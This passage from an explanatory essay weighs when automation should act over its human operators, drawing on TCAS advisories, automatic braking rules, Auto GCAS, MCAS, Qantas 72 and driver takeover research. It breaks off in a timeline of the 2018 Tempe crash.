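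Pilots can also misjudge traffic when they look out of the window. A heavy jet can descend with its nose up, so another crew may think it is climbing. The aircraft they see may also not be the one that set off the advisory.

In November 2003, ICAO amended its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The procedures also forbid pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

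The rule does not extend to traffic advisories. Until a resolution advisory sounds, the controller's clearance takes precedence. The *ACAS II Bulletin* describes a Boeing 777 crew who saw an Airbus on their traffic display, judged that it would pass too close and turned left without permission. The controller had already arranged for the aircraft to pass 9 miles apart, and the turn brought them closer together.

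A controller who loses authority over an aircraft also loses responsibility for separating it. This happens once the aircraft departs from its clearance to follow an advisory, or once its pilot reports one. But until the pilot reports the advisory, the controller may not know about the change and may keep issuing instructions, as the Zurich controller did. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. The BFU recommended that aircraft send resolution advisories to controllers automatically.

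### Why one obedient crew is not enough

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and their crews have 20 seconds to manoeuvre at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The first crew has a TCAS instruction to climb, and the second has one to descend. If we ignore the time they need to build up speed, the result of the second crew obeying depends heavily on what the first crew does.

| First crew | Second crew | Separation after 20 seconds |
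|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,000 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 500 feet |
| Descends | Descends | 0 feet |

The last row describes what happened in Japan and at Überlingen. A crew that does nothing loses half the benefit, but a crew that moves the wrong way cancels the other crew's manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL therefore advised pilots who doubt they can climb to at least stay level. It cites two 737s that were told to climb when already at their maximum certified altitude. One crew decided they couldn't climb and descended towards an aircraft that was correctly descending. The other crew climbed only about 100 feet, but this still added to the separation.

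The usual argument for letting operators use their judgement, that they may have evidence the machine lacks, is weaker when the machine coordinates the actions of several operators. A pilot may see or hear something that TCAS does not take into account, but the best manoeuvre still depends on what the other crew will do. TCAS coordinates the two manoeuvres in advance, which works only if both crews comply.

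Fischer asked why the DHL crew had not stopped descending when they heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. If they had levelled off just as the Tupolev's crew changed their minds and did the same, the two aircraft might still have collided. If each crew can decide when to deviate from the machine's advice, each has to guess what the other will do, with no time to talk. Following the advice is safer for each crew because the other crew expects it.

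A rule that only some airlines follow is dangerous for the same reason. An airline that trains its pilots to obey TCAS gains much less if other airlines train theirs to follow the controller instead, so the regulations had to agree worldwide. Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1, which Europe made compulsory in December 2015, is better at detecting when one aircraft is moving against its advisory and can reverse the advice to both.

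Following an advisory also causes little disruption at cruising altitude. The *ACAS II Bulletin* describes a 737 and an Airbus A330 that were flying the required 1,000 feet apart when turbulence shook the 737 and caused resolution advisories in both cockpits. The advisories were unnecessary, but both crews followed them, reported to the controller and returned to their assigned levels.

### Do pilots comply?

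The rule alone did not ensure that pilots complied. In a 2007 article on TCAS, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported on radar recordings from the Boston area. Only 13% of pilots responded as promptly and strongly as the software assumes. Another 63% flew in the advised direction but responded more slowly or gently, and 24% flew in the opposite direction.

Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory needless, so the 24% doesn't measure how often disobedience caused danger. The figures are also nearly twenty years old and come from one region, so they are a poor guide to compliance today. Compliance looks much higher when pilots are asked what they would do. In 2026, NASA researchers took 12 airline and business-jet pilots through imagined encounters, and all 12 said they would follow every resolution advisory. But people asked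 about an imagined emergency are likely to give the answer from their training.

Airbus responded to pilots' late, weak and wrong reactions to resolution advisories by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, first on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on when an advisory sounds, it climbs or descends at the required rate, and the pilots can disconnect it. This suits an advisory that pilots must follow anyway, since flying by hand mostly adds delay and a chance of error. Pilots still need to be able to disconnect the autopilot because ICAO allows an exception when the manoeuvre itself would endanger the aircraft.

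### Where the advice stops

Unnecessary resolution advisories are more disruptive near an airport, where aircraft routinely pass close to each other safely and a needless climb can interrupt a landing. TCAS II therefore suppresses all resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground during descent and 1,100 feet during climb.

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport near Washington collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings a year later. Its chairwoman presented the full analysis to the Senate in *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

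The helicopter's instructor pilot had told the controller that they had the jet in sight and would keep clear of it, but the investigators concluded that the helicopter's crew were unaware of the impending collision. The jet's crew heard the traffic advisory "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact. Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy with a landing on a runway the controller had offered them only minutes earlier. The aircraft kept converging, but the jet was too low for TCAS to issue a climb instruction. The jet's crew noticed the helicopter about one second before the collision.

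The controller's own conflict alert had also sounded. Homendy cites an estimate that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance, and controllers at the airport heard them often. The controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button at that moment and blocked part of the instruction.

The NTSB found that TCAS had worked as designed but had been ineffective because of its alert criteria and inhibit altitudes. The airline trained its crews to follow resolution advisories even against a controller's instructions, so the investigators thought these pilots would probably have obeyed one, which might have prevented the collision.

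### Could the limit be lower?

The NTSB attributes the present inhibit altitudes to the technology available when engineers developed TCAS II. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, has better algorithms and can use ADS-B, which lets aircraft broadcast their positions (ADS-B Out) and receive other aircraft's broadcasts (ADS-B In). According to RTCA (2024), the American body that writes the standards, the variant for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives the same resolution advisories as TCAS II, so pilots need no extra training. Another variant, ACAS Xr, is under development for helicopters.

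Investigators simulated the accident with different equipment and measured the risk of a near midair collision, which in such studies usually means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| TCAS II, as in the accident | Traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision |
| ACAS Xa with the present inhibits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, still no resolution advisory |
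| ACAS Xa with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near midair collision cut by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr in the helicopter, present inhibits in the jet | Risk cut by more than 50% |
| Spoken ADS-B alerts giving the traffic's position | First alert 59 seconds before the collision |

The 90% figure is an estimate of the benefit in one accident if the crew follows the advisory. It does not measure how many safe landings the lower limit would interrupt. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA first evaluate whether lower inhibit altitudes are feasible and then, if they are safe, require airlines to retrofit them.

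Rorie and Sadler (2026), in *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, proposed altitude limits of 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure to the 12 pilots in the NASA study. In one scenario, a jet descending to land received a traffic advisory 25 seconds before its closest approach to another aircraft, and an order to climb 10 seconds later. All 12 pilots wanted the limits changed, provided that nuisance advisories did not increase drastically. Of the 11 who suggested an altitude for approaches, seven chose 500 feet and two chose 300. The pilots thought an order to climb very close to the runway would add a lot of work, and one said that losing trust in the system would be "a disaster".

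Rorie and Sadler acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They presented the study as a response to the Washington crash, which made the pilots especially aware of the benefits. They also showed the pilots only real threats and no nuisance advisories, so the study could not test the condition on which the pilots' support depended.

The choice between 500 and 300 feet could matter a great deal. In the NASA scenario, the jet descends at 760 feet a minute, or nearly 13 feet a second. At that rate, a jet that reached 278 feet would have been at about 470 feet 15 seconds earlier, when the order to climb came in the scenario. A 500-foot limit would have suppressed that order. ACAS Xa might alert sooner, but it isn't clear that the proposal the pilots discussed would have helped in the accident that prompted it.

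The pilots also found the present arrangement confusing. It isn't obvious when the system can no longer issue a resolution advisory, and if an active one disappears as the aircraft descends past the limit, the crew may think the danger is over. Some pilots suggested that an advisory that begins above the limit should stay active below it. This would remove a false sign of safety without adding new advisories near the ground, though it would not have helped at Washington, where no advisory had begun.

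### The recommendation since January 2026

RTCA's collision avoidance committee took up the question before the NTSB finished its investigation. RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025) record that the committee had reconfirmed the old altitude limits in the ACAS Xa standard, but that the accident might change that assessment. Members agreed to write an internal report on improving safety at low altitude, for example by lowering the limits while keeping the rate of nuisance alerts acceptable. The agenda in RTCA's *114th Meeting* (2026) includes a motion to send that report to its programme management committee on 30 July.

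In May 2026, the FAA told the NTSB that it would update the standards and might revise the altitudes. The Air Current reported that the agency did not commit to requiring ACAS X in new or existing aircraft until the standards work is complete, so a change could take years to reach most cockpits. The FAA promised another update by 31 May 2027.

Congress has concentrated on ADS-B In. A House bill, the ALERT Act, would also give the FAA 180 days to evaluate different inhibit altitudes, according to a House Transportation Committee summary (2026). The NTSB objected that an earlier version did not fully implement its recommendation, because it only required a rulemaking committee to consider the results. On 17 November 2026, Senator Ted Cruz announced that the House and Senate had agreed in principle to require ADS-B In in crowded airspace (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced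 by Cruz*). Negotiators still had to settle the military provisions (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). ADS-B In would give crews earlier and better information about nearby traffic, but crews below 900 feet on approach would still get no order to climb unless the FAA also changes the inhibit.

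## When should a machine act without waiting for its operator?

Pilots must obey TCAS collision-avoidance advisories, but they take seconds to hear, understand and fly them. Airbus removed part of that delay by letting the autopilot carry out the advisories. Other machines routinely act on their own readings. Cars brake for pedestrians their drivers have not seen, and a fighter jet can pull itself out of a dive while its pilot is unconscious. But in 2018 and 2019, software acting on false readings forced two Boeing airliners into dives that killed 346 people. On the expected-cost comparison, a machine should act when its readings are mostly true and its operator would often respond too late. Several of the cases below appeared to meet that test and still went wrong.

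### How automatic braking works

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. According to IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, the system warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not act quickly enough. It can also add force when the driver brakes too gently.

Like TCAS, the software works out the time to collision from distance and closing speed. It warns first, then brakes if the time falls further. The faster the car is going, the earlier it has to brake. A car travelling at speed v that can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it has to start braking when the time to collision is v/2a. But steering 2 metres to the side at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed.

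The table assumes a stationary obstacle and a dry road on which the car can slow by 8 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest time to brake | Latest time to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 0.5 s before impact | 0.9 s before impact |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |

Up to about 50 km/h, the car can wait to brake until the driver can no longer steer round the obstacle, so braking cannot interfere with a swerve the driver was about to make. At 100 km/h it has to brake about 0.8 seconds before that point, when an attentive driver may be about to change lanes. Real systems have to start braking a little earlier, because brake pressure takes time to build up and roads are often wet.

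Drivers can usually override automatic braking by pressing the accelerator firmly or by steering. UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe, requires carmakers to let drivers interrupt the braking with a deliberate action of this kind. A driver who was not expecting the car to brake will rarely manage that within a second, so the override is more useful for ending a false activation before the car stops in traffic.

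### Does it prevent crashes?

In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Cars with warnings alone ran into the car ahead 27% less often than cars with neither system, and cars with both did so 50% less often. Of every 100 such crashes among cars with neither system, 73 would still happen with warnings alone and 50 with both, so adding automatic braking prevents nearly a third of the crashes that warnings don't.

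A much larger study in 2025 by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which American regulators and carmakers pool their data, found nearly the same benefit. It covered 98 million vehicles and estimated that automatic emergency braking (AEB) cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%. The reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models.

Neither study assigned the equipment at random, and careful drivers may be more likely to buy it. The partnership adjusted for differences in exposure by using crashes in which another driver hit the car from behind, which it assumed AEB would not affect. But a car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. If false braking causes many such crashes, the method overstates the system's benefit. The effect would have to be large to account for a halving.

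The evidence on pedestrians is weaker. The partnership found only a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Cicchino's 2022 study of pedestrians alone found a 27% reduction, but no benefit on unlit roads at night. This gap matters because about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

### Braking for nothing

Nobody has a comparable estimate of how often cars brake without cause. Regulators mostly learn about the problem from complaints, which don't show how common it is. In February 2022, for example, the American road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of needless braking.

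The consequences can be worse in a truck. In May 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. Land Line's *NHTSA* reported in late 2026 that some of the trucks had stopped completely in a travel lane and that the investigation was still active. Truckers told regulators that the shadow of an overpass, or a guardrail on a bend, had set off the brakes.

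Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* recounts how Carrie Moore's truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway and nearly hit the median after its automatic brakes activated falsely. Land Line belongs to the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which opposes a braking mandate for trucks, so it has a reason to publish such stories. The physical argument doesn't depend on them. A loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, the liquid in a tanker surges when it slows, and a sudden stop that would only alarm a car driver can put a truck across two lanes. Lewie Pugh, the association's executive vice-president, told Congress in 2024 that a system that works on cars may not work on trucks. Since a false activation is more dangerous in a truck, a truck's system should require stronger evidence before it brakes.

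### The American standard

Nearly all new American cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB) because of a promise that 20 manufacturers made in 2016. IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that all 20 had kept it for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. A car could meet the promised standard and still hit the obstacle. According to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

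Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, asks for far more. Its main requirements are these:

| What the car must do | Speeds |
|---|---|
| Avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, with no help from the driver | Up to 80 km/h (50 mph) |
| Avoid hitting a vehicle ahead when the driver brakes too gently | Up to 100 km/h (62 mph) |
| Avoid hitting a pedestrian, by day and in the dark | Up to 65 km/h (40 mph), depending on the test |
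| Brake for an imminent crash with a vehicle, even if it cannot avoid the crash | 10 to 145 km/h (6 to 90 mph) |
| Brake for a pedestrian, even if it cannot avoid the crash | Up to 73 km/h (45 mph) |

The pedestrian tests include adults who cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, and a child who runs out from behind parked cars. The car must also warn the driver of an impending crash and of any fault in the system. In the tests above 50 mph, a driver or a robot also presses the brake, although news reports usually say that the car must stop by itself from 62 mph.

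Two tests check for false activation. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test, about a third of a hard stop. The tests are sensible because metal plates and parked cars reflect radar strongly. But a regulator can learn little from two scenes on a dry test track about how the system will handle overpass shadows, low sun or the other conditions a fleet will meet in billions of miles.

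Manufacturers petitioned against the standard within weeks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) granted parts of the petitions, but the National Law Review judges that this left the standard largely unchanged. The manufacturers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. The court suspended the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the standard.

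### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the mandate's deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment, and the 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts a final rule that changes it. FenderBender, a trade magazine for repair shops, and Land Line reported the extension as already made, and NHTSA itself wrote in the headline of its announcement that the department "extends" the mandate.

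NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the extension to slow technical progress. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no figures, so it is unclear whether most cars narrowly failed or a few failed badly. The notice itself, as Land Line quotes it, also raises the concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so be barred from selling them.

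The manufacturers want a less demanding rule as well as more time. In a 2024 letter to Congress, their alliance called the rule "practically impossible" to meet with available technology and argued that NHTSA should adopt the European standard, according to Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*. The European standard, UN Regulation 152, requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to about 40 km/h. At higher speeds, the car only has to slow down before impact. The alliance's president, John Bozzella, predicted that cars built to the American rule would drive unpredictably and frustrate their owners. Manufacturers also said the American rule would lead to more needless braking, according to Boigon's (2024) *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*.

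Safety groups reject the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that the original rule gave the industry more than five years and that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. The National Consumers League (2026) objected the same day. IIHS (2024) had called even the 2029 deadline needlessly late.

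The 90% figure is poor evidence that manufacturers can comply, because a system that takes 5 mph off a slow collision counts towards it. Test results are better evidence. When NHTSA issued the rule, it could point to a 2023 Toyota Corolla that had passed its tests with a vehicle ahead. In October, IIHS (2026) found that many cargo vans and work pickups performed badly in its own tests, but at least one did well in each test. But the institute's vehicle-to-vehicle tests stop at 43 mph, so a good rating does not settle the dispute over 62 mph.

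The table of braking times suggests that the manufacturers are partly right. At motorway speeds a car has to brake while its driver could still steer clear, so preventing every collision in the test means more braking that drivers consider needless. This conflict largely disappears at town speeds. The failures in low light are a different problem, because there the cars fail to detect pedestrians, and letting manufacturers sell those cars for longer would not make them safer. The argument about false braking would therefore justify a later deadline for the high-speed tests, but not for the whole standard.

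Delaying the rule would also allow deaths and injuries that it could prevent. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year and the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion, figures that Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* repeats from a Reuters report. If one year's new cars would save 360 lives before they are scrapped, a two-year delay would forgo saving about 720, or fewer if some manufacturers comply early. NHTSA is now asking the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which is needed to weigh the harm of false braking against those 720 lives.

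### The fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force faced the same conflict between acting too late and acting needlessly in the F-16. Its pilots fly low and fast on purpose, so a system that intervened whenever the plane neared the ground would be useless to them. But some had flown into the ground because they were disoriented or absorbed in a target. Others had crashed because they passed out after a hard turn drained blood from the brain, and a warning could not have helped them.

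The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in 2014. Engineers from the Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin ranked its priorities in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system they found dangerous or a nuisance.

The software continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. As long as the path clears the ground by a set margin, the system does nothing. When the margin is about to disappear, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can override the manoeuvre with the stick or cancel it with a switch.

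Its designers set the trigger later than an alert pilot would normally leave a recovery. Besides its practical advantage, this delay increases the share of interventions that are justified. Most low dives end with the pilot pulling up, so a system that acted early would be wrong nearly every time. By the last moment, almost every pilot who was in control has already pulled up, and most of those who remain need help.

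In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 dropped into a steep dive at over 600 knots while his instructor shouted at him by radio to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began the recovery below 9,000 feet, and the pilot regained consciousness in time to help. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft and eleven people. These saves are easier to believe than most safety statistics because the flight recorder shows where the aircraft was heading and whether the pilot was trying to recover.

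### An emergency landing in Colorado

Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, takes over for much longer. It is meant for small aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot appears to have stopped responding. It picks a runway based on weather, fuel and runway length, reports what it is doing to air traffic control, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot who recovers can take back control by disconnecting the autopilot.

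Its first complete use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Both pilots were conscious, although early reports described an incapacitated pilot because the aircraft's automated radio calls had announced one. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, the pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically because of the pressure loss. The pilots chose to leave it on while they monitored it.

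The system correctly detected that the cabin had lost pressure but wrongly treated the pilots as incapacitated. That error did little harm, because the pilots could end the intervention at any time and air traffic control would have cleared a runway for an aircraft without cabin pressure anyway. One landing with two capable pilots on board is weak evidence of how well the system would work with a cabin full of frightened passengers.

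### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push its nose up when it is already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. MCAS measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down if that angle was too steep.

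MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. An earlier version also required a second kind of evidence, a high g-force, before it acted. Boeing dropped that condition when it extended the system to low speeds. It also raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but a safety analysis Boeing had sent to the FAA still gave the smaller figure. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still read high, MCAS activated again five seconds later, so its real authority was several times either figure.

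On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. In response, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in a similar way the following March, killing 157.

Both crews could interrupt the system with switches on the control column or disable it with two cut-out switches. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft. They used the cut-out switches and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and pulling back on the column, which stops other automatic trim on a 737, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds, but it had not tested them with the stall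 warning and conflicting speed and height readings that a faulty sensor also produces. The Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. When they restored the electric power to move the tail, MCAS acted again.

The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 after Boeing rewrote the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and it can never move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

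### Qantas flight 72

Extra sensors, an obvious remedy for MCAS, do not always prevent automation from acting on false data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with three angle-of-attack sensors, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. One of its three air-data computers began sending bursts of false values, including angles of attack that would have meant an imminent stall. The flight-control computers responded twice by pushing the nose down. In the first dive, the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds after the captain pulled back on his sidestick, and it lost 650 feet. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they were standing or had unfastened their seat belts.

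The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause to how the software filtered data. If a value suddenly jumped, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but they accepted a second spike if it arrived just as that period ended. The designers had considered sensors that fail and stay failed, but not this pattern of spikes, and Airbus changed the filter. The bureau knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on that aircraft type, so the protection may well have prevented more harm than it caused.

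### Hard limits and soft limits

The nose-down command on flight 72 came from flight-envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within safe speeds, angles and loads. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, a pilot cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, stall the wing or exceed 2.5 g, even by moving the sidestick as far as it will go. The Boeing 777 and 787 have soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, for instance beyond 35 degrees of bank, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it.

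With hard limits, a pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull all the way back at once and get the steepest safe climb without feeling for the edge of a stall. Soft limits let the pilot exceed them in emergencies that no designer foresaw. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at around 5 g, twice what an Airbus would allow. The aircraft landed with a damaged tail. Supporters of soft limits cite this as a rescue that hard limits would have blocked, though a limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

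The Airbus that landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 gives some support to each philosophy. The protection allowed Captain Chesley Sullenberger to glide slowly, close to a stall. In the last seconds it also weakened his command to raise the nose, so the aircraft hit the water harder than he intended. All 155 people aboard survived. No one has shown from accident rates that either approach is safer, and the fleets differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison to settle the question.

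When a sensor gives a false reading, the pilot can overcome the force that a soft limit applies but cannot override a hard limit's command until the software stops issuing it.

### Conditions for acting alone

Auto GCAS and MCAS differ most clearly in what the pilots were doing when the system acted. Auto GCAS waits until a capable pilot would already have acted, so the pilot's inaction supports its reading. MCAS kept acting while the pilots were pulling the other way, and their resistance should have counted as evidence against the sensor. A machine has a strong case for acting alone when its operator has run out of time and done nothing. The King Air is a counter-example because its pilots were awake and able to fly, so acting early can also be acceptable if the operator has plenty of time to stop it.

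A machine also needs some check on its reading before it acts. The number of sensors matters less than whether the designer has considered what the machine will do with a wrong value, including one that comes and goes. Flight 72 had three sensors and a filter and still dived, while many cars with a single forward camera brake well enough to halve their rear-end crashes.

The size of the action therefore matters more than any promise of accuracy. Auto GCAS makes one short climb, and a needless climb is rarely dangerous. MCAS could push the nose down without limit just after take-off, when there was no height to spare. But even a small action can injure people. Flight 72 was never close to hitting anything, yet a drop of 650 feet threw people against the ceiling. A large action can also be reasonable, as when Autoland flies the whole rest of the flight. Designers have to judge an intervention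 by the worst it can do in the conditions where it will happen, such as when passengers are standing in the cabin or a lorry is on snow.

An override is indispensable when a machine can keep acting for longer than a person takes to respond. An airbag is worth having without one, because nobody could use an override in time. Where there is an override, it has to be triggered by a startled operator's first movement, which for a pilot in a dive is pulling back. The Lion Air crew technically had an override but did not know what they were overriding.

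The rewritten MCAS withdraws when its data are doubtful, but withdrawal is safe only if someone is ready to take over. The automation on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, withdrew over the Atlantic in June 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, the hard limits disappeared, and the startled crew, who now had full authority, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Uber's engineers also relied on a human being ready to take over in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They kept their test car from braking hard by itself because they feared false alarms, and left emergencies to the person behind the wheel.

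## Can a driver supervise a car that steers itself?

Uber's operator in Tempe was employed to watch the road while software drove, and many car owners now do much the same in their own cars. Systems at SAE level 2 steer and control the speed but rely on the driver to keep watching. Ford's version, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain divided highways. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran, December 2026) reports that, by Ford's own count, drivers have covered a billion miles this way in five years.

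The driver of such a car keeps full authority, since pressing the brake or turning the wheel brings back manual control. Suppose the delivery van steers itself along a motorway and its software mistakes a stationary lorry for a road sign. The driver has to notice the lorry, realise that the van will not slow down, choose between braking and steering, and then act. No alert prompts any of this, because the software has not recognised the lorry. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) calls this a silent failure. In earlier experiments it cites, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually, and drivers busy with another task strayed out of their lane more often.

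It is hard for a driver to realise that the van won't brake, because until the moment it should start braking, it behaves exactly like a van that will. At 120 km/h on a dry road, hard braking has to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. If the van normally starts to slow 5 seconds before impact, a driver who waits one second past that point has 1.9 seconds left to start braking hard. The driver could brake earlier to be safe, but someone who did that at every lorry would get little use from the automation.

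Drivers also grow complacent, like other operators of reliable machines. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman imagines a car that has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and doubts that any driver would be ready to brake when it runs the thousandth.

### How long a takeover takes

In a takeover, the driver resumes manual control from the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest analysis of takeover times, covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from an alert, or from the start of the hazard if there is no alert, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

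A car at 120 km/h covers 33 metres every second.

| Condition | Takeover time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all studies | 2.72 s | 91 m |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer | 44 m more |
| No alert | 0.58 s longer | 19 m more |
| Second takeover in the same experiment | 1.00 s shorter | 33 m less |

The differences come from separate groups of studies, so they cannot simply be added together. After an average takeover, the car still needs about 69 metres of hard braking to stop, for a total of roughly 160 metres.

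These figures probably make supervision look easier than it is. Only 34 of the 520 average times came from conditions without an alert, the situation a level 2 driver has to be ready for. Only five of the studies used a real car, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, cites evidence that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Participants also got a second faster after a single takeover, but a motorist may go years between emergencies. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) adds that individual drivers can take much longer than the averages, and that collisions come from these outliers.

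Researchers have trouble measuring takeover times on public roads. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studied drivers' interventions in everyday traffic. Many of these interventions had no alert to time from, so the researchers measured the time between the driver's first action and the system's logged disengagement. This describes how drivers take over, but it cannot show how long they took to notice the hazard.

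Drivers who take over quickly may do so poorly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links alerts to takeover times 64.7% shorter, but it also links shorter times to harsher acceleration, more weaving and a moderate rise in crashes. Haste may not have caused the crashes, since a dangerous situation can produce both a quick response and a crash. Automatic steering may itself make takeovers harder. When people steer by hand, their eyes guide their hands, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how automatic steering breaks that link. In an experiment it cites, drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle swerved further and came closer to hitting it.

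### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software. It was more automated than a level 2 car, but it depended on its operator in the same way. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

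| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded or did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
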